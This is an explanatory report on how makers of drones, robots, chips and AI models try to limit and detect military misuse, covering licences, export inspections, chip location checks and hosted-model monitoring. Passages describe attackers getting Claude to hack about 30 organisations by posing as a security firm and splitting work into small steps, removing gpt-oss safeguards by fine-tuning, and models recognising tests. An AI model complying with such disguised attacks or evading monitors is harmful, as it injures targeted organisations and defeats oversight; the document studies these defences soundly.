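Developers of open-source software give up the right to choose their users. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely recognised definition of the term, states that an open-source licence cannot restrict what people use a program for. It tells developers who want to exclude evil people that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too". Some developers write licences that forbid military use. Civil Software Licenses, a project that promotes such licences, disputes the Initiative's reasoning but accepts that these licences probably don't count as open source.

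ArduPilot's developers restrict themselves instead, pledging in their code of conduct not to "knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization" of systems that use the program (ArduPilot, 2018). They may not alter the code to support weapons, or knowingly design, test or use armed systems that run it, even when they aren't acting for the project. The maintainers can reject a contribution that breaks these rules and ban the person who made it. ArduPilot has since added guidelines that bar AI coding assistants from generating code that supports weaponisation.

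Someone who downloads the program has not agreed to any of this. In a thread on the project's forum titled *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a member of the development team wrote that the team had voted to keep the project out of weapons, but could do little more than decline to support or advertise them. Another participant was uneasy about functions for dropping bags of flour or fruit, because the program would solve the same problem to drop a bomb.

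On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine used drones running ArduPilot to attack Russian bombers at their airfields. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) reports that the software handled the navigation. *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare* (Hamill, 2025) gives a Ukrainian figure of up to 40 aircraft destroyed and an American estimate of about 20 hit, 10 of them destroyed. Jason Short, one of ArduPilot's creators, wrote, "Not in a million years would I have predicted this outcome." 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* quotes another creator, Chris Anderson, who recalled launching the project from his basement 18 years earlier.

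An ArduPilot developer who had knowingly helped to arm those drones would have broken the code of conduct, though many people would consider the bombers a legitimate target. Amanda Brock, head of the open-source industry body OpenUK, told Hamill that the open-source community leaves such judgements to lawmakers, since "laws trump licensing". She said Russia could use ArduPilot just as Ukraine had, and compared restricting the software to banning knives after a knife attack. Her comparison is a good argument for leaving general flight code unrestricted, but it does not justify writing a targeting function for a weapon, which ArduPilot's rule forbids.

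Betaflight, another open-source program, is popular for small, agile quadcopters. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drone makers widely use it in attack drones. Betaflight appears to have no rule on weapons comparable to ArduPilot's. Armed drones in Ukraine fly with both programs, so ArduPilot's rule has probably affected what its developers will help with more than who uses the software.

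The owner of a closed program can refuse new users, but still has trouble recalling copies. The Norwegian company BLHeli AS made closed software that controls the speed of drone motors. It shut down in 2024, citing illegal use of its software, such as in warfare, by sanctioned countries such as Russia. Hackaday's *The End Of BLHeli_32* (2024) noted that an open-source program, AM32, could largely replace it. Several readers objected that Russia would keep using the copies it had. Another replied that shutting down could still keep the company out of court for violating sanctions, which is a good reason to stop even if it has little effect on the war.

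### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022 six robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics and the Chinese firm Unitree, published an open letter promising not to weaponise general-purpose robots, such as the four-legged machines that inspect factories, or to help others do so. They also called for regulation and said they did not object to the existing technologies that governments use for defence.

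Boston Dynamics also prohibits weaponisation in its terms of use, which gives it grounds to act against a customer that breaks them. The letter set up no inspector or penalty, so a signatory that broke its pledge would mainly risk embarrassment. Righetti and Boulanin consider such efforts very narrow and want roboticists to agree on a wider set of uses that should be off limits or call for extra caution.

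Public promises are also easy to take back. DroneLife (2019) reported that Skydio, an American drone maker that did not sign the letter, would not be in the business of building weapons. In a June 2026 interview, its chief executive, Adam Bry, retreated from that promise and called drawing red lines "dangerously misguided", according to DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026). A company can change its mind for good reasons, such as a war that makes arming its own country seem more urgent. But a customer who chose Skydio because of the promise probably had no legal way to hold the company to it.

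### Meta's ban on military use of Llama

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models under its own licence. The accompanying policy forbids use for warfare, espionage and other military purposes. Anyone who breaks the terms can lose the licence and must then delete the model. Disputes go to the courts of California.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its policy.

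Meta could do little else to enforce its licence. To enforce a licence, a supplier has to learn of the breach, identify the user and show that the user's product came from its model. It then has to bring the user before a court whose orders the user will obey. The Chinese researchers had made the first part easy by describing their work in a published paper, which most military users would not do. But a California court has no practical power over a Chinese military academy. Even if Meta had won, it would probably have recovered little money, because it gives the model away and had lost no sale.

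A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let US government agencies and their contractors use Llama for defence and national security. It later extended the exception to several allied countries. The best argument for the exception is that the original ban had restrained the US military's suppliers far more than the Chinese army, because American defence contractors have lawyers and property that a court can seize. However, the terms now depend on which country's military wants to use the model, and a supplier that makes an exception for its own government will find it harder to present the rest of its policy as a matter of principle.

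Terms of use can still be useful when a lawsuit would be hopeless. Righetti and Boulanin point out that these terms give a supplier grounds to revoke access, deny updates or blacklist a user, although they may be too weak a legal basis for holding violators to account. Denying updates is a weak threat when anyone can download the next version, but the supplier of a hosted model can enforce the same terms by closing the user's account.

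### Limits built into drones

The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, introduced geofencing in 2013. A geofenced drone compares its position, determined by satellite, with a map and will not fly in prohibited zones. No law required geofencing. DJI introduced it to keep owners from accidentally flying near places like airports, prisons and government buildings.

On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with "enhanced warning zones" based on official aviation maps (DJI, 2025). The app now alerts pilots, but the drone no longer stops, even over a nuclear power plant or a wildfire (Engadget, *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*). DJI had begun making the same change in Europe a year earlier.

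In a second post, DJI defended the decision against critics. It argued that regulators hold the pilot responsible and that none had made geofencing compulsory in more than a decade. It said that pilots with instant official approval to fly near an airport still had to wait for DJI to review their application and unlock the drone, which delayed rescue services, among others. DJI also said there was no evidence that risk had increased in Europe after the change there.

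These are reasonable arguments about a system meant to prevent accidents. But DJI also said that geofencing had always been an "educational" tool, not a means of enforcement. That is hard to reconcile with its own description of pilots waiting for permission to take off.

The American geofencing zones had little to do with war, but their removal shows that a supplier can drop a voluntary limit as easily as it adopted one, with a software update. Geofencing also depends only on a drone's location, so it restricts a bridge inspector and an attacker alike. A maker that blocked flights across a whole war zone would also ground drones used by rescue teams and journalists.

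*Human rights guidelines for commercial drone manufacturers* (Afowork, Diop and colleagues, 2026), written for a master's project at McGill University with support from Human Rights Watch, draws on interviews and case studies. It found that people can still get around geofencing and flight logs, that manufacturers have little incentive to do more voluntarily, and that current policies fail to deal with the harm to civilians, even though manufacturers publicly oppose military use. It still recommends keeping safeguards on by default and strengthening them where possible, because even imperfect ones make misuse harder and drones easier to trace. DJI, by contrast, weakened its safeguards by turning its no-fly zones into warnings.

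The four students also propose a Responsible Drone Protocol, industry standards that manufacturers and governments would negotiate, using the UN's principles for business as a basis. A new association, Responsible Drones International, would certify companies, handle complaints and carry out investigations. In time, governments might admit only certified companies to their markets.

A company with strict safeguards may lose customers to one with none. Common standards would help with this problem, which no manufacturer can solve alone, but their effect depends largely on whether the big Chinese manufacturers join and whether any government requires or rewards certification. The protocol would also be more effective for finished drones than for parts. Quadcopters that a workshop assembles itself and runs on open-source software have no manufacturer's geofence. Drone makers also have no control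 over add-ons sold by other companies. OODA Loop's *Low-Cost Drone Add-Ons From China* reports a finding by the security firm Red Balloon that shopping sites offer cheap guidance modules for ordinary quadcopters.

### Limits on modifying AI models

Customers who fine-tune an AI model can make it more dangerous than the version its developer tested. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, discuss what the law could require the original developer to do about this. Their main options are:

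- **Testing:** the developer checks whether likely modifications would make the model dangerous, and adds protections if so.
- **Monitoring:** the developer watches how customers retrain the model through its service, and cuts off anyone who, for example, trains it on chemical weapons data.
- **Caps:** the developer blocks any modification that uses more than a set amount of computing, such as 10% of what the original training took, or makes extra checks before allowing it.
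- **Vetting:** the developer examines customers before letting them modify the model.

These duties would fall on a few large companies that can afford them, which is simpler than regulating everyone who modifies a model. But no developer can foresee every modification, and a cautious one might forbid useful ones, such as a hospital adapting a model to read medical notes. The regulator might also be unable to act directly against a customer who made a model dangerous. Williams and colleagues expect some duties on original developers to be necessary. They would add rules for companies that modify models only where those companies could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

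Of the four options, a cap is the easiest to state precisely, but the amount of computing is a poor measure of danger. If the original training took 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a 10% cap allows 10²⁴ for retraining. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. Retraining a model of 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 1/200,000 of the cap. Yet a dataset that small can change which requests a model refuses. A cap is better at catching attempts to make a model much more capable in general, and the developer needs to monitor the training data to catch the rest. Williams and colleagues suggest that a cap and monitoring could be combined.

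Monitoring, caps and vetting work only while customers modify the model on the supplier's computers. If the supplier publishes the weights, only testing the model before release is still useful.

### Choosing a tool by the likely misuser

The right tool depends on who is likely to misuse the component and what that person or organisation stands to lose.

| Likely misuser | Most useful tool | Why it might work | Main weakness |
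|---|---|---|---|
| Careless owner | Design limit, on by default | Few careless people will bother to remove it | It delays lawful users unless they can unlock it quickly |
| Established company | Contract or licence | It has property and a reputation to lose | The supplier has to notice the breach |
| Reseller that needs future stock | Contract with record-keeping, a penalty and a right to end supply | It would lose more than one sale earns | Its own customers have signed nothing |
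| Trader set up for one deal | Refusal to sell | No promise or penalty will worry it | The supplier has to recognise it before the sale |
| Criminal or armed group | Design limit, or hosted access for a model | Neither depends on the user's honesty | Skilled users may get around it or switch products |
| Hostile army | Refusal to supply, or hosted access for a model | No court order will stop it | It can use intermediaries or substitutes |
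| Army that buys openly | Detailed contract, with service to withhold | It wants repairs and updates | Its government may reject the terms |

Most suppliers face several of these situations at once and need more than one tool. A maker of computing modules should write its terms for its distributors, over which it has leverage. If the likely misusers are mainly companies, a contract is fairer to everyone else than a design limit, because a design limit affects every user and a contract term affects only those who sign it. A supplier considering publishing a model's weights can expect its licence to restrain firms with a legal department, but should judge the release by what people who ignore the licence could do.

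## Watching use after the sale and acting on misuse

A supplier can enforce a contract or a licence only if it finds out that someone has broken it. End-use monitoring means checking, after supply, where a component is and what people are using it for. An official can visit the buyer of a machine tool and ask to see it. An AI chip in a data centre can reveal its rough location by responding to a signal. The supplier of a hosted AI model needs neither a visit nor a signal, because it already receives every request. A bare drone motor sends no data back to its supplier, and visiting a buyer to check on one is rarely justified.

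### Government inspectors

The United States runs three inspection programmes. The State Department's Blue Lantern covers military equipment that American companies sell abroad, and the Defense Department's Golden Sentry covers arms that the US government supplies to other governments. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, checks dual-use goods.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) explains how a Commerce check works. An analyst searches shipping and licence records for risky deliveries, and the department notifies the foreign government or company. An officer then visits the place where the goods were supposed to go, confirms that they are there and in the declared use, and collects evidence such as photographs. The officer recommends one of three ratings:

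- **Favorable:** the buyer has the goods and is following the rules.
- **Unfavorable:** there are signs of diversion or unauthorised use, which should lead to an investigation.
- **Unverified:** the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused entry or had no office at the address. The buyer should go on an internal watch list, and may go on a public one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after shipment. The audit gives results for an earlier group, the 676 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. Officers rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable because they found signs of a violation, and 94 unverified because they could not finish the check. The failure rate is therefore about 6% if it includes only the unfavorable checks,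 and almost 20% if it also includes the unverified ones.

Blue Lantern is smaller. According to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of State Department figures by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, officials began more than 390 checks in 82 countries in fiscal year 2025. They closed more than 350, and 27% of those were unfavorable. The most common reason, in 55 cases, was that someone refused to cooperate. In 20 cases officials could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in 9 they could not confirm that the foreign company existed.

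These rates don't show how much of the trade is diverted, because officials choose to check deliveries that already look risky. Some rates also change sharply from year to year because they are based on few checks. Blue Lantern's unfavorable rate in South and Central Asia rose from 17% to 50% in a year, but only about 4% of new checks, or roughly 16, were in that region.

*U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes how Golden Sentry relies on military staff at US embassies. They must make at least one routine check each quarter, and often do so during other work, such as a visit to a base where US-supplied helicopters are being maintained. For the most sensitive weapons, they inspect the security of the storage site every year and count the items by serial number. One officer told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers and looked for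 signs of tampering if a seal was broken.

In February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations, 12 of which officials had learned of from the news or social media. GAO had found in 2022 that the department's monitoring programme was not designed to detect the use of weapons for unauthorised purposes. An inspector who counts 40 missiles in a storeroom can confirm that nobody has sold those 40, but can't tell what the army hit with the ones it fired.

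Monitoring is harder during a war, when misuse matters most. In November 2024, the Pentagon had records for only 44% of the weapons it had supplied to Israel that were subject to close monitoring, down from 69% before the war in Gaza (Noury, 2025, *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked*). Investigators blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions.

Inspectors also need permission to enter. By 2022, China had allowed no Commerce checks for more than two years. That year, BIS announced that it could place a company under strict export restrictions if a check did not happen within 60 days. Officials completed more than 130 checks in China in the following year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). The threat worked because the companies wanted to keep buying American goods.

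Even an inspector who is allowed on site may see only what the buyer has arranged. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the group allegedly filled a site with dummy servers bearing copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The paper advises inspectors to check the credentials of the company's representatives against those it submitted in advance, examine labels for tampering and confirm that the machines run.

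### Why inspectors cannot follow cheap parts

BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad during the period the audit covers. Analysts chose which deliveries the officers would check by searching millions of shipping records, largely by hand. One analyst looked back 12 months and another up to five years. Follow-up was also inconsistent. Of the 94 buyers in unverified checks, 15 never went on the watch list, and one went on it 706 days after the check closed.

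The auditors calculated that officers check less than 1% of exported items a year. BIS objected that most American exports are outside its authority, and that many others, such as farm products, pose no risk. That is a fair criticism of the percentage, but officers still check few ordinary parts. Even if they checked 1% of deliveries at random, a smuggler who sent 20 parcels would have an 82% chance of avoiding every check.

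More officers would help with expensive goods but make little difference for cheap ones. If a visit costs $1,000, that is 0.4% of the price of a $250,000 server but four times the price of a $249 computing module. A manufacturer that sells a million motors in lots of 100 makes 10,000 deliveries, more than five times the number of checks BIS completed worldwide for all kinds of goods in fiscal year 2025. An officer who did visit might be unable to tell whether 100 motors on a shelf came from the right shipment, and might find no motors at all if the buyer had already built them into attack drones.

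Inspecting the distributor's records makes more sense. A maker could pick 50 serial numbers at random each quarter and give the distributor two days to name the buyers. Avellar and Grunewald propose a stricter check for AI chips, in which BIS would choose serial numbers and order the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chips were secretly in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. A maker could not reasonably demand that a customer send in the motor from a camera drone, but it can still ask the distributor for the invoice.

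### How signal delay can locate an AI chip

Satellite navigation is a poor way to track chips because the signals may not reach the inside of a data centre and someone can fake them with about $200 of equipment. The more promising method uses signal travel time. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip replies, using a built-in secret key to prove its identity, and the landmark measures the delay.

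Signals in fibre-optic cable travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore gives the maximum distance as

*D* = 200 × *T*

where *D* is in kilometres and *T* is the one-way travel time in milliseconds. Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore gets its reply after 4 milliseconds. The one-way time is at most 2 milliseconds, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of Singapore. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

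With several landmarks, the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses this reasoning to check a rented cloud chip's location without trusting the cloud company. The circles are larger than necessary because internet traffic often takes detours. For example, a message from Moscow to New York might travel 11,050 kilometres through several European cities, although the two cities are about 7,500 kilometres apart.

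A quick reply can show that a chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little. If the chip in the example answered after 30 milliseconds, it could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres of Singapore, an area that includes both Shenzhen and all of Malaysia. An owner can also delay replies on purpose to make the location vaguer. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggests setting a fixed time limit and treating a chip that answers too slowly as having failed to show that it is outside a banned area.

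Making a distant chip seem close is harder. If the system assumes ordinary internet delays, a smuggler could do it by renting a private fibre line, which avoids the usual detours and congestion. A regulator could guard against even faster links by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres a millisecond. No smuggler could beat that limit, but the 4-millisecond reply would then show only that the chip is within 600 kilometres. More chips that had not been smuggled would also fail the check, perhaps over half of them, judging by the institute's experiments with real delays. Near a border, changing the assumed speed doesn't help much. Gdańsk in Poland is roughly 100 kilometres from Kaliningrad in Russia, a difference of half a millisecond.

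The method cannot find a chip that is in a warehouse or switched off, so a smuggler could divert a shipment before anyone connects it. It also does not show who is using the chip or why. A data centre in Johor that rented its chips to a weapons laboratory in Shanghai would still pass the test. Even if the method worked well for large data centres, it would be useless for a small computing module in a drone or missile with no internet connection.

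Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It considers the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and the weaknesses significant, but still expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. It recommends combining them with physical inspections and making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after resale. Otherwise, a regulator might learn that a chip is in Thailand without knowing whether it is supposed to be there.

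The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a way to detect the diversion of exported AI chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose measuring signal delay, but it could also choose periodic inspections at the buyer's site. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can prepare for them. The Super Micro allegations support this objection.

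The main American chip industry association opposed the act in March, calling its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The act is one of three chip bills that senators have considered adding to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. The act was not yet law, and negotiators expected to publish the final defence bill later that month.

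### Monitoring hosted models

The main difficulty in monitoring a hosted AI model is the volume of requests. Suppose a host handles a billion requests a day and its software wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000. Its staff would then have 100,000 false alarms to read every day.

Hosts screen in stages. A small, fast program checks each request or answer for signs of prohibited use, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, and can block the answer immediately. A slower, more accurate model can re-examine what it flags. Human investigators review the whole account in the most serious cases. They also search for other accounts that share its payment details, network addresses or unusual phrasing, since a banned user can easily open a new account. If the evidence holds up, the host bans all the linked accounts and updates its screening software to recognise the pattern.

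Looking at whole accounts matters because users can divide a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces, as Sujan did with his drone order. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a case. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by a group that it judged, with high confidence, to be working for the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests, and gave it the work in small technical steps. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

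Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, warning affected organisations and working with the authorities. A motor manufacturer could not have responded this way, because it would have had no account to close and no record of the intended targets. But Anthropic's monitoring detected the group only after some break-ins had succeeded.

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI gave a similar account of two influence campaigns, The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who was behind it. The operators used ChatGPT to forge documents that they passed off as leaks, and some of the resulting stories spread so widely that officials denied them. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100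 articles in about a dozen outlets, but the comments they generated for social media attracted little notice. OpenAI banned the accounts behind both campaigns.

The bans stopped these operators from using those accounts, but the articles could stay online and the research centre did not need ChatGPT to keep operating. The host sees a forged letter as someone writes it, before the newspaper receives it with a false story about its origin. The host can publish a threat report to show editors which contributors don't exist and give other AI companies a pattern to look for in their own accounts.

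Threat reports are still a supplier's own account of its work, and the supplier decides which cases to publish and how much evidence to include. Some security specialists complained that Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign left out the technical details, such as network addresses, that defenders use to check whether the same group has attacked them. A supplier may have good reasons to keep such details from the attackers, but it can share them privately with other companies' security teams.

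### What to do once misuse comes to light

A supplier that learns of misuse should first preserve its records, because account logs and sales files may be the only evidence of who was involved. Its next step depends on how strong the evidence is and how many innocent people the response would affect.

A warning suits a distributor that keeps careless records or a user whose odd request may have an innocent explanation. A warning is a poor choice when the evidence points to deliberate diversion, because it gives the smuggler time to destroy files and move the remaining stock. In that case the supplier should stop deliveries and go to the authorities before it confronts the customer. Cutting off one distributor or account is usually the fairest strong measure because it doesn't affect anyone else.

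Suspending business in a whole market is much blunter. In March 2022, Ukraine's digital minister asked DJI to stop Russian forces from using its drones in Ukraine. DJI replied that it could set up a no-fly zone over the country, but that this would affect everyone's drones there. The following month it suspended business in Russia and Ukraine, telling Reuters it wanted to help ensure nobody used its drones in combat.

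The best argument for DJI's suspension of all sales in Russia and Ukraine is that the company could not tell from a shop's order whether a drone would go to a farmer or a soldier. The suspension ended DJI's direct business in both countries and made its position clear, but it caused some inconvenience to surveyors and film crews and did not keep DJI's products out of the war. Both armies kept flying DJI drones that volunteers and traders bought in other countries. To do more, DJI would have had to look for unusual orders from distributors in neighbouring countries, where many of the buyers had gone.

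In August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store vast numbers of Palestinians' recorded phone calls. Microsoft reviewed the claims and found evidence supporting parts of the report. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, explaining that it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. It continued its other work with Israel, including cybersecurity.

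Because a cloud company can switch off particular subscriptions, Microsoft could respond without cutting off the whole country. But it learned of the problem from journalists. An earlier review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft says it does not read customers' content in such reviews, and it based the September decision on its own business records. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft's decision ended its part in the surveillance but probably did little for the people in the recordings.

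Suppliers seldom do much for victims, partly because they rarely know who the victims are. A host sometimes knows and can warn the organisations that an attacker has named, as Anthropic did. A hardware maker can help victims identify the people responsible by giving investigators its sales records quickly. Under the UN principles, a supplier that contributed to the harm should also help repair the damage, and a threat report or a ban does not meet that obligation.

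### Privacy, taking sides and choosing not to look

Monitoring mostly affects people who have done nothing wrong. With chips, the loss of privacy is fairly small. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that using signal delay to check a chip's location doesn't reveal its exact position or the data it is processing. But buyers may fear that the same system could be used to shut down their chips. The security writer Schneier notes in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and disabled remotely.

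The clause quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that nobody may read the act as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A group that supports the bill says it forbids such features, but this clause doesn't stop a manufacturer from choosing to install them. A clear ban would reassure foreign buyers more. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little unless you know whose server it is in and who is using it. That is a good reason not to treat a location check as proof of lawful use, though it can still expose a chip that is in the wrong country.

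The privacy objection is much stronger for hosted models, where monitoring can expose whatever users confide. Anthropic's Clio system (Tamkin and colleagues, 2024) is a partial remedy. It uses an AI model to summarise conversations, remove personal details and group the conversations by topic, so that staff can notice a suspicious pattern without reading individual chats. Someone still has to read the conversations behind a serious alarm. A host can limit the intrusion by restricting who may read them, logging each access and deleting the data on a fixed schedule. It can also let users appeal against a ban.

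Another objection is that companies should not judge wars. Nobody elected DJI's managers, and they may know less about a conflict than the governments involved. A supplier avoids part of this problem if it acts against conduct it has already prohibited, as Microsoft did with mass surveillance, without deciding which side deserves to win. Treating both sides alike can still favor one, because a ban on sales to two armies does more harm to the one with fewer other suppliers. Continuing to sell also affects the war, so a supplier can't avoid the judgement by doing nothing. It can make the judgement less arbitrary by publishing its rules before a war starts and applying them to its own country's army too.

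Suppliers' incentive not to look for misuse may be the hardest of these problems to solve. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under American rules, Nvidia and the companies that build servers are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. The rules forbid them to avoid information deliberately, but a company that never builds a monitoring system will see fewer signs of diversion. If it builds one, each alarm may oblige it to give up a customer. A legal requirement to monitor would remove the advantage of not knowing, because competitors would have to monitor too. CSET recommends that a government-approved independent organisation run the landmark servers, so that a chip maker is not the only one to see the evidence against its customers.

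Governments face the same temptation when the customer is an ally. GAO found that the State Department had reported three violations of arms agreements to Congress since 2019 and could not document whether it had assessed most of the other 150 or so incidents for reporting.

Publicity can further discourage AI companies from looking for misuse. A host that investigates thoroughly will find more misuse and publish more alarming reports than one that barely looks, so a careless reader may conclude that its model is more dangerous. Comparing two hosts by their number of bans is misleading without also knowing how many flagged accounts each one investigated and how long it took to act.

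## Deciding whether to publish a model's weights

A supplier that publishes a model's weights can no longer vet customers, monitor use or withdraw the model. A motor manufacturer also can't track its products after sale, but it can refuse further orders, and its motors can't be copied as easily as weights can. Because a developer that publishes weights makes a single decision covering every future user, it has to take almost all of its precautions before release, whatever the terms of its licence.

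### From the first test to the decision

The developer first tests the model in fields where its help could contribute to mass harm, mainly biology, chemistry and computer security. A refusal is weak evidence of safety, because other people can remove an open model's safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss model scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, but beat the human experts' score after OpenAI retrained it. Tse and colleagues add that advanced models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, so a reassuring result may not hold in real use.

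In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer removes the safeguards from a private copy of the model, trains the copy to be as dangerous as possible, and measures its dangerous capabilities again. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls this a crucial step. It also recommends giving outside auditors full access to the weights, because they can't learn what a modified model could do just by asking the model questions. The test should imitate an attack by a well-funded team of experts, since the developer can't keep the weights from such a team once they are published.

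The developer then compares the results with those of models that attackers can already get, and the difference is the marginal risk. Ideally the developer would retrain the other models too, since comparing a retrained model with untouched ones exaggerates what the new release adds.

If the results leave doubt, the developer can widen access in stages. It might start with a few vetted organisations, then offer hosted access to the public, then let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's computers, and publish the weights last. Z.AI, which helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first had vetted security partners examine the model, then widened hosted access, and published the weights after completing its safety tests. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends holding the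 weights back until a hosted or restricted release has run long enough without substantial harm.

Suppose 5 in every 100 models that pass the laboratory tests are too dangerous to publish, and a three-month hosted trial exposes half of those. Running the trial before publishing would reduce the number of dangerous models released from five to two or three, but lawful users of the other 95 would have to wait three months. A trial can miss dangers that appear only after retraining, so some vetted testers need permission to modify the model.

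Finally, the developer decides. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is acceptable even if others strip the safeguards or retrain the model for harm, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with protections, so access stays restricted or proceeds in stages.
- **Red:** the model crosses a line such as serious help with biological weapons, so the developer suspends the release.

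Developers accept less risk when they release open weights than when they host a model, because a host can still catch some misuse after release. However, they do not share a standard for how much risk is too much. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

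OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI tested whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the company's "High" danger level in biology, chemistry or computer security, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without it.

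Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, imagined an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget of at least $1 million but could not build a model comparable to gpt-oss-120b from scratch. They made a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused requests. They then trained one copy to do as well as possible in biology, with the help of a web browser, and another in hacking. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

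The models used for comparison were three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what a determined user might get out of it.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and scored lower on OpenAI's other three tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It was generally the strongest of the open models but did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On most tests, at least one existing open model matched or nearly matched the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser.

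Training for hacking achieved much less. The retrained model scored slightly higher on professional-level exercises, but the difference could have been chance, and no version of gpt-oss scored above o3. In simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from errors such as misjudging how long a command would take or abandoning a promising approach, and had little to do with security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching a private copy of some software for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live network.

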